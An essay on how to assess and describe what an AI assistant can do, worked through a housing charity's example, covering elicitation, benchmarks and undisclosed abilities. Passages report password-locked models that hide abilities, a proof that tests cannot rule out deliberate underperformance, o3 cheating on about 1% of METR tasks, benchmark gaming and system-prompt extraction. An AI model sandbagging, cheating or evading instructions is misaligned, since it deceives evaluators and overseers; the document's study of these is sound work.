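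Harding and Sharadin think most people in the field work with a definition, which they call the orthodox analysis, that allows for both points. It holds that a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions. Bad results with one prompt don't count against the ability if another prompt gets good ones, as often happens.

### Success by coincidence

They argue this is still too generous. Suppose Kevin gets every vase right because he has seen them all before and memorised their labels. He has shown that he can recognise those vases, but not that he can detect forgeries. Or suppose he is separating shabby vases from well-kept ones, and the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones.

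A user might tell a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then ask for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't done any addition. If testers put the right answer into every prompt this way, the model could get a perfect score, and the orthodox analysis would credit it with the ability to add. So Harding and Sharadin add a third requirement, non-coincidence, under which accidental success must not count as evidence of an ability.

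Google's language model BERT did well on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, but researchers found in 2019 that much of its score came from shortcuts, such as answering yes if the two sentences shared enough words. When the researchers wrote examples on which these shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT did worse. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset they were using to test its causal reasoning.

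A model that uses a shortcut can still have an ability, though. *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises the question of whether a shortcut like BERT's might be a modest competence of its own. Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin had a rule of thumb that worked on every vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries by using it. A shortcut is a problem when it and the ability would give different answers. Suppose the charity's assistant tells everyone who mentions a deposit that the landlord must protect it in an official scheme. That is right for most tenants but wrong for a lodger who shares the landlord's home, so a test with no lodgers in it would miss the error.

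### The conditional analysis

To rule out coincidence, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea about human ability. According to the "conditional analysis", which has roots in Hume, a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* describes two well-known problems with this analysis. A good golfer who has just missed an easy putt is still able to sink easy putts. Someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets might take one if they chose to, but be unable to choose to.

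In Harding and Sharadin's version for models, a model can do something if there is some set of background conditions under which, across the range of queries, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. The word "reliably" allows for occasional failures, like the missed putt. They use "trying" as shorthand for an output's being directed at a task, without implying that models want anything.

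In ordinary speech, something can be able to do a thing without wanting anything. Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* gives the example of steel being "able to" withstand a certain pressure. Santorio explains that such sentences require some state of the subject to be enough, in suitable circumstances, to bring about the result.

Harding and Sharadin suggest finding out what an output is directed at by changing the input. If a model asked "What is 23 + 34?" is adding, its output should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to say 57 whatever happens fails the first check, because it will still output 57 when the sum is 24 + 34. A model that outputs 58 for the original sum and 59 for the new one, however they are worded, passes both checks, so its output is directed at adding even though its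 answers are wrong.

Testers then throw out the outputs that weren't attempts and count the successes among the rest, repeating this under several sets of conditions.

### Can anyone test what an output is directed at?

Harding and Sharadin concede that their check can't separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, as genuine understanding and a perfect imitation of it might. They also concede that it doesn't suit translation well, because almost any change to the text is relevant. Behaviour alone never proves which explanation is best, so researchers may have to examine the calculations inside the model, which the charity probably can't do with a model it rents.

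An assistant will rarely give housing advice in the same words twice, so an adviser has to judge whether the advice itself has stayed the same. And changing a relevant fact doesn't always change the right answer. A landlord in England has 30 days to protect a deposit, so one who has left it unprotected for 40 or 50 days has missed the deadline either way. But an adviser can choose changes that ought to matter, such as 10 days instead of 40, and see whether the advice changes. This will expose an assistant that gives everyone the same paragraph, but it won't show whether the model understands housing law.

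A harder case for the definition itself is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt ever gets it to attempt hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. The red sweet example raises the same problem. Harding and Sharadin say they could amend the definition to require that some way of doing the thing be practically available to the model. For a model that produces text, this depends on how probable the relevant text is.

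Excluding non-attempts also causes a practical problem for anyone describing a product. Suppose the charity asks 100 questions, the assistant declines or changes the subject 30 times, and 63 of the other 70 answers are right. The assistant succeeds 90% of the time when it tries, but a tenant gets a correct answer only 63% of the time. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) separates capability from propensity (roughly, what a system tends to do) and criticises tests that confuse the two or mix in refusals. When people care about what a model will do in practice, as tenants do, Harding and Sharadin also recommend reporting how often it tries.

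### Is "some conditions" too easy to satisfy?

A housing lawyer who pastes in the right regulation and asks a narrow question may get an excellent answer. If that works reliably, the model can answer such questions according to both the orthodox analysis and Harding and Sharadin's. That ability is not much use to a tenant who types "landlord wont give money back what do i do".

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has a capability only if its average performance across a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. Suppose the charity puts the same 100 questions to its assistant in five styles and gets 91, 74, 70, 66 and 59 right. The orthodox analysis uses the best score, 91, while the stricter definition uses the average, 72. *The Master Key Hypothesis* also distinguishes latent capabilities,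 which prompting or similar methods can bring out, from absent ones, which would take more training.

Which definition to use depends on why someone is asking. A safety tester who wants to know the worst a determined person could get out of a model should look for the best prompt. A charity that promises help to tenants should look at the model's average performance across the ways its tenants write, and also at its performance on the style it handles worst, since some tenants write that way.

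Harding and Sharadin partly answer this objection by also allowing for abilities specific to a deployment. To assess one, testers hold fixed whatever the deployer controls and vary only what users can vary, which in a chatbot is mainly the wording. Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that only showed him vases he had memorised, even though he can't detect forgeries in general. But a model still counts as having a deployment-specific ability if only one way of asking works, and a tenant may not know that way.

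### The model, the product and the tenant

Harding and Sharadin use "model" in the narrow sense that excludes instructions and filters, which they treat as background conditions. They add that anything that stays fixed in every test can reasonably count as part of the thing being tested. The charity's system prompt, advice pages and filters stay fixed, so it should test and describe the product rather than the model alone.

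A model may be able to do something that the product cannot. The rented model might explain Scottish tenancies well, while the charity's filter blocks every question about them. Harding and Sharadin say that a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability but lacks it in that deployment. They compare this to a person faced with a vase in thick bubble wrap, who can still break vases but not that one. A missing tool can have the same effect. The *Abilities* entry describes a trained tennis player, miles from any court and without a racquet, who can serve in general but not at that moment. A model that works out notice periods well with a calendar is in a similar position if the charity hasn't connected one.

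Conversely, if the charity keeps its advice pages up to date, the product can state rules that are newer than the model's training data.

What the tenant can do with the assistant also differs from what the assistant can do. The assistant may calculate notice periods correctly from the right dates, but a tenant who doesn't know which dates matter will leave them out and may get an answer that doesn't apply to their case. Conversely, people can do things with a product that the product can't do alone. Harding and Sharadin give the example of inexperienced programmers who might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it itself. Similarly, an assistant with no connection to the courts can't file a defence to an eviction claim, but a tenant who follows its explanation may be able to.

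"Can help you fight an eviction" is therefore a claim about tenants, so the charity would need to watch some tenants use the assistant before making it. A provider's score for the model alone wouldn't be enough, and neither would the advisers' marks if they had written all the questions themselves.

### "Answers", "usually answers" and "is designed to answer"

The verb in the charity's draft sentence is "answers". Linguists call this kind of sentence a habitual, as in "Mary smokes after work". A habitual resembles a generic, which is a general statement about a kind of thing. Leslie's *Generics* gives the example "kettles boil water", which is still true if one kettle has a broken element.

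A generic sentence can be true despite exceptions, and it doesn't indicate how many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "humans are right-handed", although over 90% of humans are. Adding "usually" can make a false generic sentence true, as when "books are paperbacks" becomes "books are usually paperbacks".

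So one wrong answer doesn't make "answers your questions about renting" false, and it is hard to say what would. On some theories, a generic is true if the thing happens whenever conditions are normal. The charity then couldn't excuse bad answers about eviction, because eviction is a normal thing for a tenant to ask about. The linguist Ariel Cohen proposes that many generics are true if members of the group are more likely than not to have the property, both overall and within each obvious subgroup. On this view, "Bees are sterile" is false even though most bees are sterile workers, because queens are fertile.

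In the earlier example, the advisers marked 47 of 50 deposit answers and 29 of 50 eviction answers correct. Both scores are over half, so the draft passes Cohen's test if that test applies to habituals. But most people would not say that an assistant answers eviction questions if it gets 21 of 50 wrong. A sentence can satisfy a theory of generics even when its author has no grounds for what a reasonable reader would conclude from it.

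"Usually" is at least a claim about frequency, but the charity has to decide what to count. If 80% of tenants' questions are about deposits and the rest are about eviction, those marks suggest the assistant is right about 87% of the time. "Usually right" would be fair for tenants as a whole but poor guidance for someone with an eviction notice.

"Is designed to" makes a claim about the people who made the assistant rather than the assistant itself. The charity wrote instructions and connected advice pages so that the assistant would answer questions about renting, so it is designed to do so, even if its answers are bad. The phrase would be false if the charity had only put its logo on a general chatbot, and it is false of the model the charity rents, which nobody built to answer questions about renting. The phrase is easy to defend, but a tenant learns little from it, and for the reason Grice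 explained, readers will assume that the charity mentions the design because it works.

### Why "cannot" claims more than "can"

If "can" means that the model reliably succeeds in some conditions, "cannot" means that it doesn't reliably succeed in any, whatever the prompt, tools, settings or skill and patience of the user. Testers can establish "can" by finding one set of conditions that works, but they can't try every set to rule it out. Harding and Sharadin's procedure has this gap, because testers try several sets of conditions but a model lacks the ability only if no set works. If the charity asks 200 questions about Scottish tenancies and the assistant declines them all, the charity has good evidence that the assistant nearly always declines questions like those.

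"Cannot" is also stronger in ordinary English than in this technical sense, because it seems to rule out succeeding even by luck. Doing something once doesn't prove that you are able to do it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't repeat it. But Santorio points out that it sounds contradictory to say that someone is unable to hit the board on this throw and will hit it by luck.

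People's intuitions about ability are less clear after the event. Boylan (2019) observes in *Abilities and Success* that once someone has surfed a wave, we feel forced to concede that they were able to. Beforehand, saying "I can surf that wave" is a claim to have control over the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes a weaker sense of ability, in which anyone who rolls a six was able to roll one, from a stronger sense that requires control.

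A deployer that copies the word "cannot" from a technical report can therefore mislead its readers. In Harding and Sharadin's sense, UNIFORM isn't able to write a tenancy agreement, although it might produce one by chance. A tester could correctly report that a model "cannot" do something, meaning that it doesn't do it reliably. If the charity puts the same word on its website, tenants will probably understand that it never happens, and one occurrence will prove the charity wrong. This matters most for harms that are serious even if they happen only once. Harding and Sharadin accept that, for something like hate speech, a single situation in which a model produces it may be a concern.

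"Cannot" is safer when the reason is the product's design. If it has no telephone connection, the assistant can't phone a landlord, and the charity can say so. No wording a tenant tries would change that, although the charity would have to revise the sentence if it added a telephone connection.

Sometimes neither "can" nor "cannot" fits. Santorio gives the example of Ava, who has a ticket in a fair lottery. It is odd to say that she is able to win and equally odd to say that she is unable to. The charity's marks for eviction questions, 29 out of 50, are a bit like this. "Can answer eviction questions" overstates the result and "cannot" is false, so the charity would do better to give the number.

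### Readings of the charity's sentence

"Our assistant answers your questions about renting" could mean any of the following:

| Reading | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The charity designed the assistant to answer questions about renting. | Nobody did any work to fit it for that purpose. |
| The rented model can answer them. | No prompt or setting brings reliable answers, or the good answers are coincidences. |
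| The product can answer them. | Answers are unreliable with the charity's own instructions, pages and filters in place. |
| Tenants can get answers by using it. | Tenants often leave out facts it needs, or word questions in ways that bring wrong answers. |
| It normally answers them. | Ordinary questions on a common subject, such as eviction, often get wrong answers. |
| It answers all of them. | It gets one question wrong or declines it. |

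In every row, "answers" could still mean only "responds to", which would make the draft true of almost any chatbot. Kenny also points out that, given a pack of cards face down, I can pick on request a card that is either red or black, but I can't pick a red one on request. Likewise, an assistant may be able to produce an answer to any question about notice periods without being able to produce a correct one.

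If "answers" means "answers correctly", the charity knows that the first reading is true and the last is false. Its marks support the claim that the product can answer questions about deposits, provided that the advisers chose typical ones, but not the same claim about eviction. The marks don't show how well the product answers questions that tenants type themselves, unless the advisers' questions came from tenants. The charity has some evidence for the narrower claim that the product "can answer common questions about deposits".

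## Abilities that testing fails to bring out

The charity's assistant got 29 of 50 eviction questions right with one set of instructions. Suppose the advisers change the instructions so that the assistant first asks what date is on the notice and whether the landlord lives in the same home. It now gets 38 of the same 50 questions right. The underlying model hasn't changed, so the first test understated what it could do.

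Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in a test and what it could have shown with better elicitation. In this example the gap is at least 18 percentage points. Nobody can say how much larger it is, because nobody knows the best result that any instructions, tools or extra training could produce. The gap is a practical case of the difference between competence and performance. A charity that overlooks it may tell tenants that the assistant can't do something that a tenant could get it to do by asking differently.

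### Ways to get more out of a model

The easiest thing to change is the wording of the prompt. A model asked to work through a problem step by step writes out intermediate results, which it can use in its final answer. A tenant could ask for this, though few would think of it. It takes more effort to add worked examples, which are several questions with good answers whose pattern the model follows. A tenant who needs the chatbot couldn't supply good answers about eviction, but the advisers could put some in the system prompt.

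Tools, such as the calendar for notice periods, reduce what the model has to do by itself. The charity decides which tools to connect, but a tenant can always count the days and type in the result.

Repeated attempts can help because a model's output varies. If each answer to an eviction question had an independent 58% chance of being right, at least one of five answers would be right nearly 99% of the time (1 − 0.42⁵). In practice, though, attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reports that on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a system running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Trying again helps only with the rest. Someone also has to pick out the right answer, which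 a tenant asking about an eviction usually can't do.

More computing time lets the software generate more reasoning or take more steps before it replies. The charity pays for this time and sets the limit. Further training, usually called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, often using examples of the task done well. The provider can fine-tune the model, and so can a specialist if the provider allows it, but a tenant can't.

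The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses several of these methods when it tests for dangerous abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research suggesting that such methods can improve a model about as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computation would.

That estimate seems to come from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To compare methods that researchers had tried on very different tests, they measured each method's gain as C′/C. Here C is the compute used to train a model, and C′ is the estimated compute needed to train another model that, without the method, matches the first model's score with it.

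"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses published results rather than new experiments, so most of its estimates are minimums. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. On those tests, the tools therefore improved results by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

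| Method | Gain, as a multiple of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | 10 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 |
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | 1 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 |
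| An agent that splits up the task and learns from mistakes | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 |
| Training on instructions and human preferences | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 1 |

The figures 5 and 20 are minimums, not the ends of a range. Davidson and colleagues reported that most of the methods were worth more than 5 times the compute, and some more than 20. They don't have much confidence in any single estimate, and the last row of the table shows how much the gain depends on the task. Researchers are also more likely to publish a method that worked. The figures are from 2023, and providers have since built several of these methods into their models and apps, so a tenant may now get step-by-step reasoning without asking for it.

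### What is left after the provider's own work

In March 2024, METR published an attempt to measure how much an outsider could improve a model that its provider had already refined. METR built agents, which are programs that let a model choose an action, see the result and choose again. It gave them 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, answering difficult science questions using the web, and making rough numerical estimates.

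With the same simple agent program, OpenAI's further training raised GPT-4's success rate on the tasks from 5% for the raw version to 30% for the version released in June 2023. METR then improved the program by adding tools for browsing and editing files. At each step, the improved program also had the model propose eight actions and took the one rated highest by a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. The success rate rose to 38%, an increase too small to be statistically significant.

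This suggests that a customer who rents a finished model already has most of the easy gains, at least for the sort of task the provider trained it on. METR cautioned that it may have exaggerated what OpenAI's training added, because its staff had spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the raw model. On the other hand, they couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 with full access to its weights, and they left many obvious techniques untried. METR expected substantial room for improvement.

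It also ran two popular open-source agent programs on the same model, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. This is probably the most useful result for the charity, which is unlikely to invent a much better way of prompting but could easily write instructions that make the model perform worse. If the provider's own app handles a question well and the charity's assistant doesn't, the charity should suspect its own set-up first.

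METR couldn't say how much ability its agents had left unused, because nobody knew their full ability. Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. He trained models to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. He then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover it completely, and training on one locked ability could unlock others.

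Roger warns that fine-tuning may be less reliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model is better at the task than any person. This is a serious problem when testing a model's ability in advanced mathematics, but a smaller one in housing advice, where the advisers can write good answers themselves.

### When the tests become too easy

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an agent will succeed half the time. Testing begins with elicitation, in which staff use a small, separate set of tasks to choose a suitable agent program and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each of the main tasks and check whether it cheated or ran out of its computing allowance. The process takes at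 least a week or two.

Test results have become very imprecise. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on its assumptions that the test had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that Opus 4.6 had succeeded on almost all of them, which means its score depended on a few hard tasks.

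METR has since added much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Some of the difficulty comes from tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

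Elicitation is also harder for tasks where an expert has to mark every answer. Someone looking for the best prompt for a programming problem can try a hundred prompts and let a computer mark the results. An expert can mark far fewer, so the search ends much sooner, and a poor score may just mean that nobody found the right prompt. The charity needs an adviser to mark each answer about eviction, so it will probably compare only two or three sets of instructions.

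### Scores that are too high

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks, the standard sets of automatically marked tasks, sometimes make a model look weaker than it is and sometimes stronger.

A benchmark can understate ability for trivial reasons, such as a website asking the agent to prove that it is human. Testers who run hundreds of tasks can't afford to spend much on each one. But benchmarks can also overstate ability, because developers can train on any task defined precisely enough to be a benchmark. Test questions, or close paraphrases of them, also leak into training data. Some developers reward habits that only help in tests. For example, always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions, but a doctor needs to know when the model is unsure.

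METR's time horizon may be easy to distort. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models were in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer that trained heavily on them could have raised its model's time horizon, perhaps unintentionally, without making the model better at anything else.

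Tests also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are hard to interpret because they compare a projection with measurements of different kinds of work. Still, they give deployers good reason not to copy a benchmark result into a product description.

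Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding a few long, realistic tasks and having people examine the results closely. In their first experiment, they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, although someone had to step in once when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on development and nearly all the rest on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a test that only checked whether the app was published would have missed.

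One success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to find out what an agent could do in favourable conditions, because such abilities may soon become common. The charity needs to know how well the model works in ordinary conditions, and its own test could overstate this in one way while understating it in another. If the advisers wrote clear questions with all the relevant dates, the score is too high for tenants who leave the dates out. If a filter blocked six questions because they mentioned violence, the score is too low for the model itself, though it is accurate for the product until someone fixes the filter.

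### A lower limit but no upper one

Researchers often say that tests can establish a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one, usually because testers may have missed a prompt that works. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues mathematically that tests still couldn't establish an upper limit even if testers asked every possible question.

Mahran sorts all possible inputs into groups, putting two inputs in the same group if the system can't distinguish them, and calls this sorting the system's partition. The main assumption is that the reply depends only on the group. The reply to an input *s* is then *E*(*P*(*s*)), where *P* puts the input into a group and *E* turns the group into a reply.

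Suppose two tenants ask about unprotected deposits, and one of them is a lodger in the landlord's home. The correct answers differ. If the assistant doesn't distinguish the two cases, it gives both tenants the same reply and gets at least one answer wrong, which a tester can catch by asking both questions. Two right answers therefore prove that the assistant distinguishes the cases.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that an assistant can't distinguish the cases. It may distinguish them and still give both the same reply, because nothing prevents *E* from treating two groups alike. More generally, a system that draws every distinction a weaker system draws could reproduce the weaker system's behaviour exactly, and no test that looks only at replies would tell them apart. Such tests therefore can't rule out deliberate underperformance. On this argument, testers can conclude that a distinction is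 missing only if they assume that the model cooperates.

The proof is sound, but its assumptions limit what the charity can take from it.

Mahran's guarantee that a pass establishes a lower limit holds only if the testing is exhaustive. The charity can't try everything a tenant might type. It can treat its 50 questions as the whole test, but then the guarantee covers only those 50, and any claim about other questions rests on ordinary statistical inference.

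The argument also depends on the same input always getting the same reply and on nothing carrying over from one question to the next. Most chatbots vary their replies at random. Mahran counts the random number behind each reply as part of the input, which is legitimate but makes exhaustive testing even less realistic. A product that remembers earlier conversations breaks the second condition, although testers can often turn the memory off.

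A model is "cooperative" here only if it knows which distinctions the tester draws and passes whenever the distinctions it draws itself would allow it to. A model that tried its best but misunderstood a badly worded question would not count as cooperative. The missing upper limit is therefore a problem for ordinary testing too, even when nobody suspects the model of hiding anything.

The lower limit that a test sets on ability is narrower than it may appear, because a model can distinguish two questions without being able to answer them. Mahran gives the example of a system that copies its input back, which distinguishes every input from every other but is competent at nothing. To establish a lower limit, testers need right answers that aren't coincidental, which was Harding and Sharadin's third condition. A model that has memorised the test doesn't meet this condition, so benchmarks can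 overstate ability even though tests are supposed to set a lower limit. That limit applies only to the tested questions in the tested conditions, and people overstate a model's ability when they assume that it will do equally well elsewhere.

The theorem proves only that a capable system *could* imitate a weak one perfectly, not that any real model has the skill to do so or has gained any tendency to from its training. Someone deciding whether a model could help make a biological weapon may have to take that possibility seriously. But the charity can usually set it aside and treat 200 declined questions about Scottish tenancies as good evidence that tenants will rarely get an answer.

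Mahran's argument also applies to the person marking the test, which may be more useful to the charity. A volunteer who doesn't know that the deposit rules differ for lodgers will accept the same answer for both tenants, and that pass will look the same as one from a housing solicitor. A better marker will solve this, and a second marker who knows different things may too, but harder questions won't. The charity could check its markers by adding some wrong answers to the pile and seeing whether they notice.

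### Which gaps matter to tenants

AISI points out that people differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. AISI is concerned with criminals, but the same differences help determine what the charity needs to tell its readers.

Tenants can sometimes bring out an ability that testing missed by wording a question differently. If the assistant declines a formal question about Scottish law but answers "my landlord in glasgow wants me out", then answering Scottish questions is part of what the product does, even if the charity didn't intend it. The charity should either block those answers properly or tell tenants that nobody has checked them. Tenants can also miss out on good advice by leaving out a detail the assistant needs. If it does much better on eviction when it knows the date on the notice, a line beside the chat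 box saying "Tell it the date on your notice" will help more than a general warning about mistakes.

The charity can close other gaps itself by rewriting the assistant's instructions or connecting a calendar. Tenants don't need to hear about these gaps. The charity should make the improvements it can afford, test the assistant again and describe the version tenants will use.

The remaining gaps are ones that only a specialist could close, for example by fine-tuning the model or by generating a hundred answers and training a second model to choose among them. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model that cost $200 million to train, 1% would be $2 million and 0.01% would be $20,000. A criminal group might pay the smaller sum, so the provider and government testers have good reason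 to look for abilities that such a group could bring out. But knowing that a laboratory could get the model to answer 49 of the 50 eviction questions correctly doesn't help a tenant with a hearing next week.

An ability that only specialists could bring out can later become available to everyone. Once a provider builds a specialist's method into its next model, every tenant who uses that model gets the benefit, along with any ability the charity had thought was out of reach.

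The charity can't use the published figures to estimate how well the assistant will work for tenants, because specialists produced those figures, mostly with programming problems and exam questions. But it could ask a dozen tenants to use the assistant without coaching, then have an adviser try to get better answers to the same problems. If the adviser does much better, the charity should describe the tenants' results and tell readers what the adviser did differently.

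## Abilities that the deployer is not told about

Suppose the charity lets tenants send photographs so that the assistant can comment on mould or a broken boiler. Its advisers try 50 pictures of damp walls and mark the replies. None of them asks the assistant where a picture was taken, and the product page doesn't mention locating photographs. But the rented model may be able to identify a street from the view through a window, and someone could use it to find a former partner who has moved away by sending in a picture the partner posted online.

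An ability like this can be missing from the charity's description for four reasons. It may be unknown to everyone, including the provider. The provider may know about it but not have disclosed it. The provider or the charity may have blocked it, so the model has the ability but the product doesn't normally show it. Or an update may have added it after the charity wrote the description.

### How users found that ChatGPT could locate photographs

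On 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models that could crop and transform images and search the web while working on an answer. The next day, BGR (2025) reported a viral trend in which people gave ChatGPT a picture and asked where it was taken. The models zoomed in on shop signs, street markings and menus. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) describes a small test in which ChatGPT located five of eight photographs. It wrongly guessed that a photograph from Birmingham came from the north of England, and PetaPixel warned that ChatGPT gives wrong answers confidently.

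*o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a match between o3 and Sam Patterson, a strong player of a game about guessing where photographs were taken. o3 made the better guess in only two of five rounds, but it won narrowly on points because those two guesses were so close to the true locations. Patterson also attached false GPS coordinates to some pictures, and o3 detected that coordinates in suburban Bangkok didn't fit a scene from Andean coffee country. These tests are tiny, but it is hard to locate an unfamiliar place by luck.

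In the card, OpenAI reports testing whether the models would identify people in photographs. It doesn't mention their ability to work out where a photograph was taken, which OpenAI already knew about from an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers tests of this ability, "geolocation", and warns that it could expose people who don't want to be found, but adds that the model mostly couldn't get more precise than the city. A deployer who had read both cards would have had no warning that the newer models could be more precise.

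It isn't clear why OpenAI left the ability out in 2025. The company may not have tested it, may have tested it and withheld the results, or may have thought it unimportant. Agarwal and Jain (2026) had the same difficulty when they compared published scores in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. They marked missing scores "not reported", which could mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it and didn't publish the result, left it out for strategic reasons, or thought it didn't apply. They stress that a missing score doesn't establish a missing ability. Sometimes it suggests that the model has the ability. The leading developers in their survey no longer report scores on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, apparently because it has become too easy.

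In an earlier and smaller discovery, about a product rather than a model, Willison (2024) noticed in November 2024 that ChatGPT's new search feature could use a visitor's location without asking permission, presumably by working it out from their internet address. Willison got ChatGPT to print part of its system prompt, which told the model to search the web for questions about local weather or businesses. OpenAI may have documented the use of location somewhere, but users had little reason to suspect it.

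### When leaving an ability out misleads people

If nobody knows about an ability, the charity can't name it, and leaving it out isn't dishonest. But the page is misleading if it implies that it lists every ability, for instance by promising that the assistant "only" answers questions about renting. The charity can't justify that promise because it knows that tests miss some abilities.

Once somebody discovers an ability, the public can be told about it, but telling them may do harm. If an adviser finds that the assistant can work out where a photograph was taken, the charity should probably tell the provider and block the ability or switch off photo uploads before it tells the public. Security researchers treat software faults in roughly this way. Waiting makes less sense once newspapers have described the ability, because the people who still don't know about it are then mainly potential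 victims. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide* notes that most people are unaware that these tools can locate their photographs even without GPS data. A line such as "Photos can show where you live, even with location turned off" would help them and would teach a stalker very little.

If a provider knows about an ability and doesn't disclose it, the charity may honestly publish a page that misleads tenants. Under the European consumer rules, taking care doesn't necessarily excuse a trader. The provider's best reason for silence is that naming an ability can help a criminal, but a provider can usually name an ability without explaining how to use it. In the o3 card, for example, OpenAI reports that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and it gives scores for several tests without printing the dangerous answers.

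Blocked abilities are the ones deployers most often describe wrongly. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify people in photographs, and it refused more than 98% of the time in the company's tests. According to the current web version of a later system card (OpenAI, 2025), o3 refused every ordinary request of this kind and 95% of adversarial ones, while o4-mini refused 88% of adversarial ones. So a deployer could accurately write that these models "won't normally identify people", but not that they "can't".

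The charity's own instructions can also act as a block. OpenAI tests whether users can talk a model out of a customer's instructions, for example by telling the model to act as a maths tutor that mustn't give away the answer and then trying to trick it into doing so. On following instructions in the right order of priority, o3 did about as well as its predecessor o1, and o4-mini did slightly worse. If the charity blocks Scottish questions with one sentence in the system prompt, it should expect a few tenants to get answers anyway.

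Telling users that an ability is blocked is usually harmless, because a single refusal would reveal it anyway, and it saves time for a tenant who needs to look elsewhere. The exception is a block that is easy to get round and guards something dangerous. If a charity with such a block announced "We have stopped our assistant from locating people", it would invite people to get round it. The charity should fix the block before announcing it.

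### What a system card tells a housing charity

The o3 card is long and in places candid. It covers how often the models refuse harmful requests, how often they invent facts, whether they treat people differently because of their names, and how much they could help with biological weapons, hacking and AI research. Outside organisations did some of the testing, and one of them, METR, found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts.

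The charity needs to know how often the model is right about English housing law when the tenant is upset and can't spell. The closest result in the card is o3's perfect score in a category called "regulated-advice", but that score measures whether the model's output broke OpenAI's policy, not whether its advice was correct. OpenAI also had professional translators put a general exam into 13 languages. The results are some use to a charity whose tenants don't all write in English, though the exam isn't about housing.

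A provider couldn't reasonably be expected to test every customer's subject, but it could tell the charity when the model's training data end, which filters come with the rented version, what kinds of questions the model is known to get wrong, and how long that version will stay available. The charity has to find out the rest by testing its own product.

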